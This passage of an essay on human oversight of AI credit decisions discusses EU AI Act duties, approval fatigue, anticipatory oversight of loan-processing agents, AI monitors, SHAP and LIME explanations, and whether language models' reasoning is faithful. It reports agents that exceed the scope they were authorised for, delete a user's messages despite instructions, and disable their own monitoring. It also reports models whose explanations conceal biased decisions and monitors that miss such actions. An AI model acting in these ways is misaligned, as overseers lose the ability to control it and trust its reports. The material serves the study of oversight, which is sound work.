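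One reply to Green is that oversight is only one of several duties under the AI Act. The provider must also manage risks and test the system, and Article 27 will require deployers of credit-scoring systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use. This partly provides the justification Green wants. But in that assessment a bank only has to describe its oversight measures, not prove that they work, and no authority has to approve the assessment before the bank starts using the system.

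Another reply is that if the bank must justify the model before using it, loan officers will decide alone in the meantime, and they may do worse than the model. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment chose no better than chance without AI. The AP also notes that people have biases and that their reasoning is not always more transparent than an algorithm's. A fair version of Green's test would therefore compare the model and its overseers with the process they replace. This is compatible with Green's proposal, but it would allow some systems with obvious faults because the old process was worse.

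The demand for democratic approval is much harder to apply to a private company than the demand for evidence. Voters have a claim to decide how a welfare office treats them, but no public body is the obvious one to approve a bank's lending model. A financial supervisor could do it, at considerable expense, but would need the power to refuse approval, which Ofqual's advisers lacked. A bank can, however, run a seeded-error test on closed files before using the model on live applications, and I see no good reason for the law not to require this.

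### Blame without control

An overseer who cannot prevent mistakes may still take the blame for them. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system can absorb the moral and legal responsibility for its failure, which protects the technology and the people who built it.

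Formal authority can hide how little control a person has. The EDPS gives the example of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose software unexpectedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. The pilots were in command, but they had inadequate training, knew only the little that the manufacturer had chosen to tell them about the software, and struggled to override it. Two planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019.

At the bank, the log of a wrongful refusal names the officer who approved it. It probably does not show that she had four minutes for the file or that the employer's letter was on a screen she had no time to open. Anyone investigating the mistake will identify her before the manager who set the staffing level. The bank could record the queue length and the documents on display with each decision. The EDPS recommends a root-cause analysis after failures, explicitly to avoid scapegoating.

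Holding officers personally responsible is still useful, because those who never answer for an approval have less reason to read the file. It is difficult, though, to limit that responsibility to what they could control. An officer who had ten minutes to read a file and ignored a letter on the first page is responsible for the mistake, but if she had four minutes and the letter was on page 30, the responsibility lies mostly with whoever set her workload.

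### The doubts of financial regulators

In 2026, several financial regulators began to question whether review of individual outputs could remain the main safeguard. In May, Alexander (2026) reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system, had suggested that keeping overall accountability mattered more.

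The FSB published 12 draft practices for financial institutions on 10 June. The first four concern organisation-wide governance, including the role of the board and senior management, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB consults on sound practices for responsible adoption of AI* (2026). The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* says the limits of human review at scale shaped the FSB's oversight recommendations.

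Holding directors accountable addresses the worry about scapegoats better than the worry about errors. A director who is responsible for 10,000 loan decisions has a strong reason to find out the hit rate, but somebody still has to measure it and catch the mistakes. A second AI system could help monitor that many decisions. The bank would have to test that system the same way it tests its officers, and check whether the two systems make the same errors.

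Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said on 30 June that relying on a human in the loop for every action of an AI agent was "unlikely to be realistic", and that more sophisticated governance might be needed (Breeden, 2026, *Agents of change*). Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, described this as a potential shift after years in which the Bank had insisted that existing rules were sufficient. Breeden was discussing agents that trade and make payments. A bank can have someone spend ten minutes reviewing a loan application, but not each of the thousands of steps that such an agent might take in a day.

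## Overseeing AI agents

An AI agent carries out a whole task instead of producing one output for someone to review. According to Nannini and colleagues, agents differ from other AI systems because they break a goal into smaller tasks, use outside tools such as databases and email, take intermediate steps without asking, change records or send messages as they go, and adjust their plans to the results. The AI Act has no separate category for agents, so one that assesses creditworthiness is a high-risk system, just as the bank's scoring model is.

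Suppose the bank replaces the model with an agent. For each application, the agent gathers documents, queries the credit register and the bank's own databases, asks the applicant for anything missing and drafts a decision. This takes 200 steps per application, or two million steps a month for 10,000 applications. The agent gets 500 drafts wrong, as many as the model did.

At step 60, the agent opens the payroll records of the woman who took parental leave and notes "unemployed for one year". The remaining 140 steps build on that note. The officer receives a consistent, well-documented draft refusal, and the employer's letter is one of dozens of files the agent has opened.

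Some harms show up only across many cases. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) imagine an agent that manages a research leader's appointments. It has a good reason for each meeting it declines, but over a week it turns away mostly students, because they tend to ask at short notice.

Agents also take actions that nobody can undo. An officer can reverse a loan recommendation before the letter goes out, but can't take back the information once an agent has emailed the applicant's employer about the loan.

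Finally, agents can produce work faster than people can read it. The usual measure of how much an agent can do alone is its *time horizon*. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a research group that tests AI models, defines this as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the agent should succeed half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025. Agents usually finish several times faster than a person would, so a reviewer may receive more than three working days of expert work after a few hours, with an even chance that it is wrong. METR's tasks are mostly well-specified software problems, and agents do worse on messier work, which probably includes loan files.

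### Four ways to oversee 200 steps

The bank's officers could approve every step, approve only the steps with serious consequences, set limits before the agent starts, or audit its work afterwards. Under the table's assumptions, an ordinary approval would take ten seconds, and each application would have five consequential steps that take a minute each to approve. The limits would send one application in ten to an officer for ten minutes, and auditors would spend half an hour on each of 500 completed runs.

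| Arrangement | Hours a month | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every step | 5,556 | Errors that take more than ten seconds to notice |
| Approve five consequential steps | 833 | Errors in the other 195 steps |
| Set limits beforehand | 167, plus the time to write them | Errors that nobody foresaw |
| Audit one run in 20 | 250 | Errors in the other 19 runs, and harm already done |

Approving every step takes longer than working without AI. Officers could decide all 10,000 applications themselves in 3,333 hours, at 20 minutes each. Approving every step is also a poor way to find mistakes. If one bad step is enough to spoil a draft, about one step in 4,000 is bad, and an officer who approved steps all day would see a bad one every day and a half.

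Approving only consequential steps requires knowing which steps are consequential. Ordering a credit report and sending the letter are obvious candidates, but the note at step 60 is not, because it only changed a working file. The officer who approves the letter could still catch the mistake, but only by going back to the documents, which takes ten minutes rather than one.

Limits take little further work once someone has written them, and they can stop an irreversible action before it happens. But no officer would see the other 9,000 applications, so Article 22 of the GDPR would probably apply to those decisions.

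Audits can reveal patterns like the one with the students, but auditors may become less strict over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examined people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Reviewers' approval rate for GitHub Copilot's code rose by 9.1 percentage points. Better code could explain some of the rise, but people who reviewed several agents became more lenient towards most of them by similar amounts.

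The bank can combine limits, approval of consequential steps and audits. Together these would take 1,250 hours, less than the 1,667 hours officers would spend reading every file for ten minutes.

### How people answer an agent's requests

Most of the evidence on approvals comes from programmers, whose coding agents ask permission before running commands or changing files. After enough requests, people stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls *approval fatigue*.

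*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, reports the largest test of whether people catch dangerous commands when an AI agent asks for permission. In the test, 1,053 paid testers worked with Anthropic's coding agent, and at some point in each session Anthropic replaced the command in a permission request with a clearly dangerous one. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

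The testers were not working on their own projects, where they would have had more to lose, and Anthropic was promoting an automatic alternative to manual approval. However, the company's usage data support the same conclusion. Users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes before starting. They may disagree with plans more often, but a plan also gives them something they can judge. At the bank, an officer could probably say more about "treat the gap as unemployment" than about the database query that led to it.

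In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Fewer than half said they read requests carefully, about a fifth said they approved them by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that approving requests defeated the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

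Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code written by an AI agent, 61% still often approved some of its actions without a close look. Reviewing the code can miss such actions, because an agent can delete data or read a secret file without leaving any trace in it. Similarly, a loan officer might check every sentence of a draft decision without noticing which databases the agent had searched to write it.

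*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that missing or inadequate user review had contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the approval request contained too little information for the user to judge the action, for example because it named a script without showing what the script would do.

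### Whether agents fit Article 14

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the abilities Article 14 requires of overseers, from monitoring a system to stopping it, presuppose a kind of control that is difficult to establish over agents. People would have to understand in real time what the agent is doing, and it would have to be technically possible to halt or reverse its actions. An automatic shutdown works only if someone has foreseen the event that should trigger it, and reversing an action requires a safe state to return to.

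Stopping the bank's scoring model left it in a safe state, with applications queued for an officer. An agent stopped at step 120, however, may already have ordered a credit report, asked the applicant for documents and updated half of her customer record, so an officer has to work out what it did before anyone can continue. Gardhouse and colleagues add that strong oversight is expensive and can remove the independence that made the agent worth buying.

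They also think the Act requires too little of deployers. In their reading, the general duty to follow the provider's instructions does not clearly extend to setting up complex oversight. That reading is narrow, and a regulator could well reject it.

Article 14 requires oversight measures to be proportionate, so an agent's provider doesn't need to have a person read all two million steps. But the oversight must still be effective, even if that makes it slow.

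Nannini and colleagues take a stricter view, concluding that a high-risk agent cannot currently satisfy the Act if its behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace. The bank's agent might still pass if the provider kept its version and tools fixed, recorded every step and tested it again after each change. As of early 2026, the AI Office, the Commission's body for AI, had published no guidance specifically on agents.

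### Anticipatory oversight

Baum and Laux's account of human oversight included a manager who caps the size of loans before the system runs. Baum and colleagues develop this into a proposal for agents, which they call anticipatory oversight. People specify in advance what the agent should do and within what limits, let it work, inspect the results and revise the specification for the next run. At the bank, the specification might contain:

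- **Purposes:** Recommend a decision under the bank's lending rules, and put accuracy before speed.
- **Boundaries:** Read the file and the credit register, but don't contact employers or send letters.
- **Considerations:** Don't hold parental leave against an applicant.
- **Triggers for handing over:** Stop and ask an officer if two documents conflict or if there is a gap in employment.

The last item brings back real-time review for selected cases, so the proposal supplements ordinary oversight. The third item would have saved the woman's application if someone had thought of parental leave beforehand. Otherwise, an analyst inspecting completed runs might notice that the agent had refused many applicants with career breaks and add the rule for later applicants.

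For this to work, the specification has to preserve reasons and exceptions, people have to be able to compare the agent's conduct with it, and revisions have to reach the agent reliably. A rule in the agent's instructions may not be enough. Yan's study of permission rules, described below, opens with a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting" and then watched it delete messages from her inbox. The bank could enforce its boundaries more reliably by giving the agent no access to email.

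Baum and colleagues also want the person who sets the specification to answer for harm within her role, even if she did nothing wrong. She would have to explain and justify what she specified, and would be to blame only if she could offer neither a justification nor an excuse. They acknowledge that the documents could create an appearance of control that nobody exercises, and that regular inspection takes a lot of time. Their account of responsibility covers only a single person supervising agents, and they say it would need further work to cover an institution such as a bank.

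Two experiments suggest that limits set in advance can work, but that people may not set them firmly enough. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without a software background to supervise a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. People who decided whether to allow each action individually blocked about 60% of these seven, while those who had first written rules for four kinds of action blocked only about 40%. The study took participants about 11 minutes on average.

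The rules did little because people set 81% of them to "ask me" and then approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Some of those actions may have been welcome. For example, nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, although the task didn't require it.

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested precise limits instead. They gave three coding agents tasks such as deleting old files, often without saying whose files they could delete. The agents regularly tried to change things outside the permitted scope. When the researchers added a sentence stating the scope, the agents attempted no such action in 384 runs. This is a best case, because the researchers derived the limits from the benchmark's correct answers, and the bank would have to write its own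 limits without such answers.

Baum and colleagues accept that organisations should wait before using high-risk agents if effective oversight requires these conditions and current technology cannot meet them. They think the evidence so far favours waiting.

### AI that monitors AI

A second AI system could read all two million steps. In Anthropic's test, an automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and its performance did not decline in long sessions. A monitor that caught 89% of the bank's 500 bad steps would miss only 55.

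At this scale, even a low rate of false alarms would be a problem. If the monitor wrongly flagged 1% of the good steps, officers would receive about 20,000 false alarms a month, or 45 for every real error it caught. Officers would soon have the same reason as programmers to click without reading.

The monitor may also miss what the agent missed. Yang and colleagues found that the automatic checkers in three coding products, including Anthropic's, approved 54–93% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. Anthropic's far better result came from plainly dangerous commands, whereas most of the actions in Yang and colleagues' experiment looked ordinary and broke limits that nobody had stated to the agent or the checker. Using a stronger model as the checker did not consistently help, but stating the limits cut the checkers' miss rate for these actions from 67–92% to 8–26%.

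At the bank, a monitor that reads "unemployed for one year" in the agent's notes has no basis for flagging an error. It needs the payroll records and the employer's letter as well as the rule on parental leave. Yang and colleagues found that showing checkers the results of earlier steps reduced misses from 9% to 2% when the limits were explicit, but didn't help overall when the limits were not explicit.

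People are not necessarily a good backup for the automatic check either. Anthropic's figures imply that testers caught about 15% of the dangerous commands that the check caught, but only 6 of the 116 (about 5%) that it missed. Adding the testers to the check would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. OpenAI has also disclosed incidents in which its agents weakened the monitoring meant to supervise them (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, October 2026).

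Article 14 requires oversight by "natural persons", so whether this arrangement satisfies it depends on what people still do. If the monitor alerts an officer who can examine the case, overrule the agent and stop it, the monitor is a tool for human oversight, much like the chart of daily refusals. This is less clear if the monitor blocks a step and the agent finds another route without alerting anyone. Anthropic's product usually works this way, but it returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and the company recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

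Under Baum and colleagues' proposal, people could oversee an agent without seeing each blocked step, as long as they had set the limits, inspected the results and kept the power to intervene. The bank would need to name these people and give them time for the work. If it installed the monitor but assigned nobody to check for what the monitor missed, no person would be overseeing either AI system.

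## How explanations are produced and whether they help

The bank's officers can question a recommendation from a scoring model or an agent more easily if they can see what led to it. The EDPS wants such systems to give operators a clear rationale for each decision and a confidence score. How a provider can supply that rationale depends on the model. A person can follow some models from the inputs to the result, but others are so complicated that a second program has to estimate afterwards which inputs mattered.

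### Readable models and opaque ones

Anyone can check a simple credit scorecard by hand. It might start every applicant at 50 points, add one point for each €100 of monthly income above the average, and deduct eight for each missed payment. Such a model needs no separate explanation. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) states, "The best explanation of a simple model is the model itself".

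*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) also counts logistic regression as readable, at least for someone with some training. Logistic regression is a formula that turns weighted inputs into a probability. Górski says financial institutions often prefer simple methods because their staff find them easier to work with.

A large neural network combines its inputs using millions of numbers, few of which a person can interpret. The most widely used explanation software changes the inputs, records how the output changes and summarises the pattern, without examining those numbers. The summary may be a *feature attribution*, which scores how much each input contributed to the output, or a *counterfactual explanation*, which states what would have had to be different for the result to change.

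A readable model can still be wrong. If a bank's scorecard deducts 12 points for any gap in employment, it will treat a woman who took parental leave as badly as an opaque model with the same penalty would. But anyone who reads the scorecard can notice the deduction before the bank refuses anyone.

### Shapley values

Suppose only two of the model's inputs matter, income and arrears (overdue payments), and the bank refuses anyone who scores below 45. The average score is 50, which is also what an applicant with average income and average arrears would get. One applicant, an electrician, earns more than average but has fallen behind on several bills. His income with average arrears would give a score of 62, and his arrears with average income would give 30. With his actual income and arrears, he scores 38, so the model recommends refusing him.

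His score is 12 points below average, and an attribution has to divide those 12 points between the two inputs. But the effect of each input depends on which one the software fills in first.

| Order | Effect of income | Effect of arrears |
|---|---|---|
| Income first, then arrears | 62 − 50 = +12 | 38 − 62 = −24 |
| Arrears first, then income | 38 − 30 = +8 | 30 − 50 = −20 |
| Average of the two orders | +10 | −22 |

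The averages in the last row are the *Shapley values*, named after Lloyd Shapley, who worked out in 1953 how to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the people who took part. They add up correctly: 50 + 10 − 22 = 38. For a model with n inputs, the value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here S is any set of inputs other than i, |S| is the number of inputs in it, and v(S) is the score when the inputs in S take the applicant's values and the rest take average values. The second bracket is the change in the score when input i is added to S. The first bracket is the weight on that change. It equals the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. With two inputs, S is either empty or contains the other input, and both weights are ½. For income this gives ½ × 12 + ½ × 8 = 10.

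Lundberg and Lee brought this formula and several existing explanation methods together under the name SHAP. They proved that, for a given way of computing v, only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the contributions add up to the actual score, an absent input gets no credit, and if the model changes so that an input contributes more, that input's share doesn't fall.

The calculation grows quickly with the number of inputs. A model with 40 inputs has about 1.1 trillion possible subsets of inputs, so the software usually estimates the values from a sample.

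### LIME and counterfactual explanations

*LIME*, another widely used method, replaces the complicated model with a simple one that is roughly right for similar applicants. For the electrician, it would generate several thousand applications like his, with slightly different incomes and arrears, and obtain the real model's score for each. It would then fit a simple formula to these scores, giving more weight to the applications closest to his. The formula might show that each additional missed payment lowers his score by four points. LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L measures how far g departs from the real model f, π sets how much weight nearby cases get, and Ω is a penalty for complexity.

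LIME's explanation depends on which cases someone chooses to count as nearby. Suppose the real model stops deducting points after the third missed payment and the electrician has missed six. If LIME tries only five, six and seven missed payments, the score will not change, and LIME will report that his arrears hardly matter, although they are the reason he was refused.

A counterfactual explanation is easier to use. With his current income and average arrears, the electrician would score 62 and pass. He needs only seven more points, so paying off part of what he owes may be enough. Other counterfactuals are useless as advice. Górski gives the example of an applicant who learns that the bank would have accepted them at 50 or younger. They can't act on this, except perhaps by complaining of age discrimination.

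An attribution doesn't predict what will happen if an input changes. The electrician might expect that bringing his arrears down to the average would remove the −22 and take him to 60. The actual result is 62, because his income counts for more when his arrears are average.

These methods show what influenced the score, but not whether the refusal was right. Górski argues that technical explanations often give consumers nothing they can act on, and that a lender should also have to justify its decision in legal terms.

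### How explanations can mislead

Two methods can explain the same score differently without either being wrong. A program that started from the average applicant and changed one input at a time to the electrician's value would report +12 for income and −20 for arrears. A program that started from the electrician and reset one input at a time to the average would report +8 and −24. Both methods identify arrears as the main problem, but when two inputs matter about equally, the choice of method can decide which one a refusal letter lists first.

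Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME doesn't produce Shapley values with its usual settings, because its designers chose those settings by rule of thumb.

Results also depend on the baseline, the score the explanation starts from. According to *The Explanation Game* (2019), this is typically the average output or the output for an input chosen to suit the subject. Suppose the bank compares the electrician with the applicants it accepted last year, who had higher incomes than his and few arrears. Their typical score is 70. Replacing their income with his gives 66, replacing their arrears with his gives 40, and replacing both gives 38, as before.

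| Compared with | Baseline | Income | Arrears | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The average applicant | 50 | +10 | −22 | 38 |
| Last year's accepted applicants | 70 | −3 | −29 | 38 |

His income now counts against him, although neither he nor the model has changed. Both rows are correct, but they use different baselines, and an officer who sees only "income: −3" can't tell which one was used. An explanation should therefore state its baseline.

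A less visible choice is how the software handles the inputs it leaves out. The original definition of SHAP uses the average score of applicants who share the known inputs. If people in one postcode earn more than others, filling in the postcode alone raises the expected score, so the postcode gets credit even if the model never uses it. Software can avoid this by treating the inputs as unrelated, but then it has to score unlikely applicants, such as very high earners with twenty missed payments. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that this choice is consequential and that the proof of uniqueness leaves it open.

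Developers can also deliberately make a model's explanations misleading. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built deliberately discriminatory models, including one that judged German loan applicants by gender, and got both LIME and SHAP to produce explanations that did not make the sensitive input stand out. The models' decisions about real applicants remained just as discriminatory, so comparing outcomes for men and women would still have revealed the gender discrimination. A regulator who suspects discrimination should therefore ask for the decisions as well as the explanations.

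### Rudin's case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) that lenders, courts and hospitals shouldn't need such explanations. If an explanation matched the model in every case, it could replace the model. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and the reader can't tell which.

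Rudin also denied that readable models have to be less accurate, at least when the inputs are meaningful facts in a table, as in a loan application. One of her examples was COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate the risk that someone will reoffend. COMPAS can draw on more than a hundred factors, but a handful of rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted reoffending about as well. In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest to explain opaque credit models. Rudin's team instead submitted a readable model that was about as accurate as neural networks.

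The main reply is that readable models don't always match the accuracy of complex ones. For images, speech and free text, they usually perform far worse. Even for tabular data, each provider has to check on its own data whether a readable model is as accurate. Lundberg and Lee developed SHAP because complex models often achieve the highest accuracy on large datasets. Readable models can also become too large to understand, and a list of 500 rules isn't much more help to a loan officer than a neural network.

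Suppose a readable model were less accurate than the bank's current one, getting 6% of recommendations wrong instead of 5%. The bank's officers now catch 40% of errors and wrongly reverse 2% of correct recommendations, which leaves 490 mistakes a month. To do equally well with the readable model, they would have to catch about 50% of its 600 errors without reversing more correct recommendations. Readability might help them do that, but the experiments described below give little reason to expect it. The stronger argument for readable models is that developers and auditors can find a fault such as the deduction for parental leave before anyone uses the model.

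Rudin suggested a rule that does not require settling the dispute in general. A company that wants to use an opaque model would have to report the accuracy of the best readable alternative, and could not use the opaque model if the two were equally accurate. For credit scoring this seems reasonable, since the provider already has the data and building a second model is a small expense for a system that makes 10,000 decisions a month.

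### What language models write about their own decisions

A language model can explain an answer fluently, either in reasoning that it writes before the answer (its *chain of thought*) or in a justification afterwards. The explanation is *faithful* if it reflects what produced the answer. Fluency is not evidence of faithfulness, since the same model could argue just as fluently for the opposite decision.

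Researchers have tested faithfulness by adding something that influences a model's answer and checking whether the model mentions it. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) added hints about the answer to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models, mostly from 2025, up to 2,500 invented loan applications in pairs that differed in one detail, such as the applicant's gender or religion. They then looked for details that changed decisions but that the models cited in at most 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

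The applications in one pair differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 refused one and approved the other. Its explanation for the refusal was the debt-to-income ratio, and its explanation for the approval was that good credit outweighed the same ratio. Neither explanation gave religion as a reason. Across all the pairs, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but it cited religion in only 12.4% of the flipped decisions. Five of the seven models favoured women, by 1.5 to 2.8 points. Two of the seven favoured applications written in a formal tone, by 3.3 and 4.4 points.

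These effects are small, and some may not be unfair. The altered applications may also have differed in ways nobody intended, although a quality check had removed 42% of the candidate details. The method can also miss cases of influence. Grok 4.1 Fast often mentioned an applicant's background and dismissed it as irrelevant. Arcuschin and colleagues counted that as disclosure, so a model could pass the test by calling the background irrelevant even if it had influenced the decision.

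More favourable results come from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They asked 18 models to judge, for example, whether a person earned more than $50,000 or would soon leave a job, and to explain each answer. Other language models then predicted the answer for a slightly different person, with and without the explanation. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

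gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If observers predicted 80% of answers correctly without explanations and 85% with them, the explanations would have removed 5 of the 20 percentage points of error, a gain of 25%. The gains for the 18 models ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped observers more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, which suggests that the models have some access to their own reasons. But 5–15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five observers made the wrong prediction.

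The two studies are compatible. An explanation can give a good idea of how a model treats most applicants while leaving out a factor that changes 4% of decisions, because such a small influence barely affects an observer's average accuracy. Explanations may therefore help an officer who wants to understand the model's general approach, but an auditor can't rely on them to find discrimination.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) deleted written reasoning steps one at a time to test whether they mattered to the answer. In most general-purpose models, fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary. In OpenAI's o4-mini, which had learned to reason through trial and error, 74–88% were necessary on five of six tasks. The tasks included deciding whether a film review was positive, which a model can do without writing anything down, so unnecessary steps there aren't necessarily false. *Lie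 to Me* (2026) similarly concludes from earlier tests that faithfulness depends on the task and the structure of the reasoning as well as on the model.

For the newest models, outsiders depend largely on what developers publish. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of unfaithful reasoning: the text may justify an answer that was already fixed, the model may need to produce the text even though the words don't describe what it computes, or the wording may carry hidden information. Each kind requires its own test, and Davies and Bearman found that no leading developer reports a full set. Anthropic's published scores show some unfaithful reasoning throughout, but less in its more powerful models. OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, suggest that its reasoning is less faithful in some situations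 than a previous model's.

### What interpretability research can offer a regulator

*Interpretability* research examines the computations inside a model instead of the text it produces. It can help answer narrow questions, such as whether gender influences a model's decisions and whether the provider can remove that influence, but it can't yet fully explain to a regulator why a large model refused a particular applicant.

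*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested language models on hiring decisions. Simple instructions not to discriminate had worked in earlier, less realistic tests. But when Karvonen and Marks added details such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points by race or gender. The models favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men, yet their written reasoning gave only neutral reasons. They also responded to clues such as a historically Black college on a CV, so deleting names would not have been enough to prevent the bias.

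A language model represents each text internally as long lists of numbers. Karvonen and Marks averaged these numbers for texts about men and for texts about women, and used the difference between the two averages as the model's internal marker for gender. They made a similar marker for race. While the model assessed a CV, they moved its numbers to the midpoint between the two groups. This reduced the differences in interview rates to less than 2.5 percentage points in every test, and usually to less than one. General ability fell by less than half a point for some models and by up to 3.7 points for others.

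A regulator could ask a provider to carry out such an edit and then check the result with paired applications. But the technique requires access to the model's internals, which a bank that rents a model over the internet doesn't have. Someone must also suspect that a characteristic, such as parental leave, matters before they would look for a marker of it.

Paired applications on their own need no such access. Arcuschin and colleagues had a language model propose the details to vary, so the test depends less on what an auditor thinks to check. When they secretly instructed a model to favour or disfavour certain applicants, their method detected 85% of the hidden biases. This is probably the more practical tool for most supervisors today.

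### Whether explanations help people catch errors

Even an accurate explanation protects applicants only if it changes what the officer does. Early experiments were discouraging. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked about 3,800 people to estimate the prices of New York flats with help from a model. Participants who could see how the model worked were better at predicting its output when it used only a few inputs. But seeing its workings made people worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

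Bansal and colleagues (2021) had people judge reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Participants who saw explanations were no more accurate with the AI's help than those who saw only its confidence.

Later work has mostly confirmed that the average benefit is small. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 27 articles. People who had AI advice with explanations did 0.52 standard deviations better than people without any AI, but only 0.09 better than people who had the AI's advice alone. An effect of 0.09 would move a typical participant from the 50th to about the 54th percentile. In the most reliable studies the effect was 0.05, which could easily be chance,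 while in the least reliable it was 0.28. The effect was 0.11 for feature attributions and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but the difference is too uncertain to favour either.

Reviews in medicine disagree more. In *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, explanations improved performance in five of 13 studies, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found that 23 of 34 studies reported better diagnoses. But many of those studies compared doctors before and after they received AI help, so the advice itself may account for much of the improvement. The same review found that explanations raised doctors' trust or confidence in 24 of 33 assessments, which is beneficial only if the AI is reliable enough to justify it.

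Language models can make the problem worse because they can generate arguments for any recommendation. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) varied how persuasive the explanations were. The explanations appeared to increase people's reliance on the AI without making their decisions more accurate or their confidence better founded. Persuasive explanations also slowed people down, and fewer participants outperformed the AI than with a neutral explanation or none.

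More trust can still reduce the total number of mistakes. Suppose explanations make the bank's officers more willing to agree with the model, so that they catch 35% of its errors instead of 40% but wrongly reverse 1% of correct recommendations instead of 2%. They now miss 325 errors and add 95, for a total of 420 instead of 490. In an experiment that measured only accuracy, the explanations would appear to help, even though the officers have become a weaker safeguard against the model's errors and 25 more of those errors reach applicants.

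### When explanations help

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides the remedies for over-reliance into those that make people consider the evidence themselves and those that help them understand the system. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested the first kind with 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Some participants had to make a decision before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for the suggestion, or click to request it. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions than participants who simply received an explanation, but they least liked the designs that helped most.

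Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) argued that people ignore explanations because checking takes effort, and that they check when the effort seems worthwhile. In five experiments with 731 participants, an AI suggested the way out of a maze. In hard mazes, participants who could see the suggested route highlighted accepted fewer wrong answers, because following a line is much easier than solving the maze. Explanations that were hard to follow did not have this benefit. Paying people more for correct answers also reduced over-reliance.

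In a loan file, a pointer to the evidence does the job of a highlighted route. An explanation that reads "Gap in employment: −12" leaves the officer to search the whole file, while "Gap in employment, March to February: payroll record on page 12, employer's letter on page 30" lets her find a mistake in a minute. The explanation must also point to evidence against the recommendation, because physicians in the dermatology trial described earlier usually abandoned their own correct answer when they thought a source supported the AI's wrong one.

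Feedback may matter as much as the explanation itself. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed the 74 studies behind the meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, again comparing the person and AI together with whichever did better alone. When people received explanations but were never told the right answers, the combination did 0.31 standard deviations worse. When they received both explanations and feedback, it did 0.30 better, though that figure rests on few results and the true effect could be zero. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

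A plausible reason is that people need to see outcomes to learn which explanations accompany mistakes. None of the 74 studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them may explain the pattern. If the pattern holds, the bank is at a disadvantage because its officers seldom find out whether they were right. Closed files with known outcomes could give them some practice.

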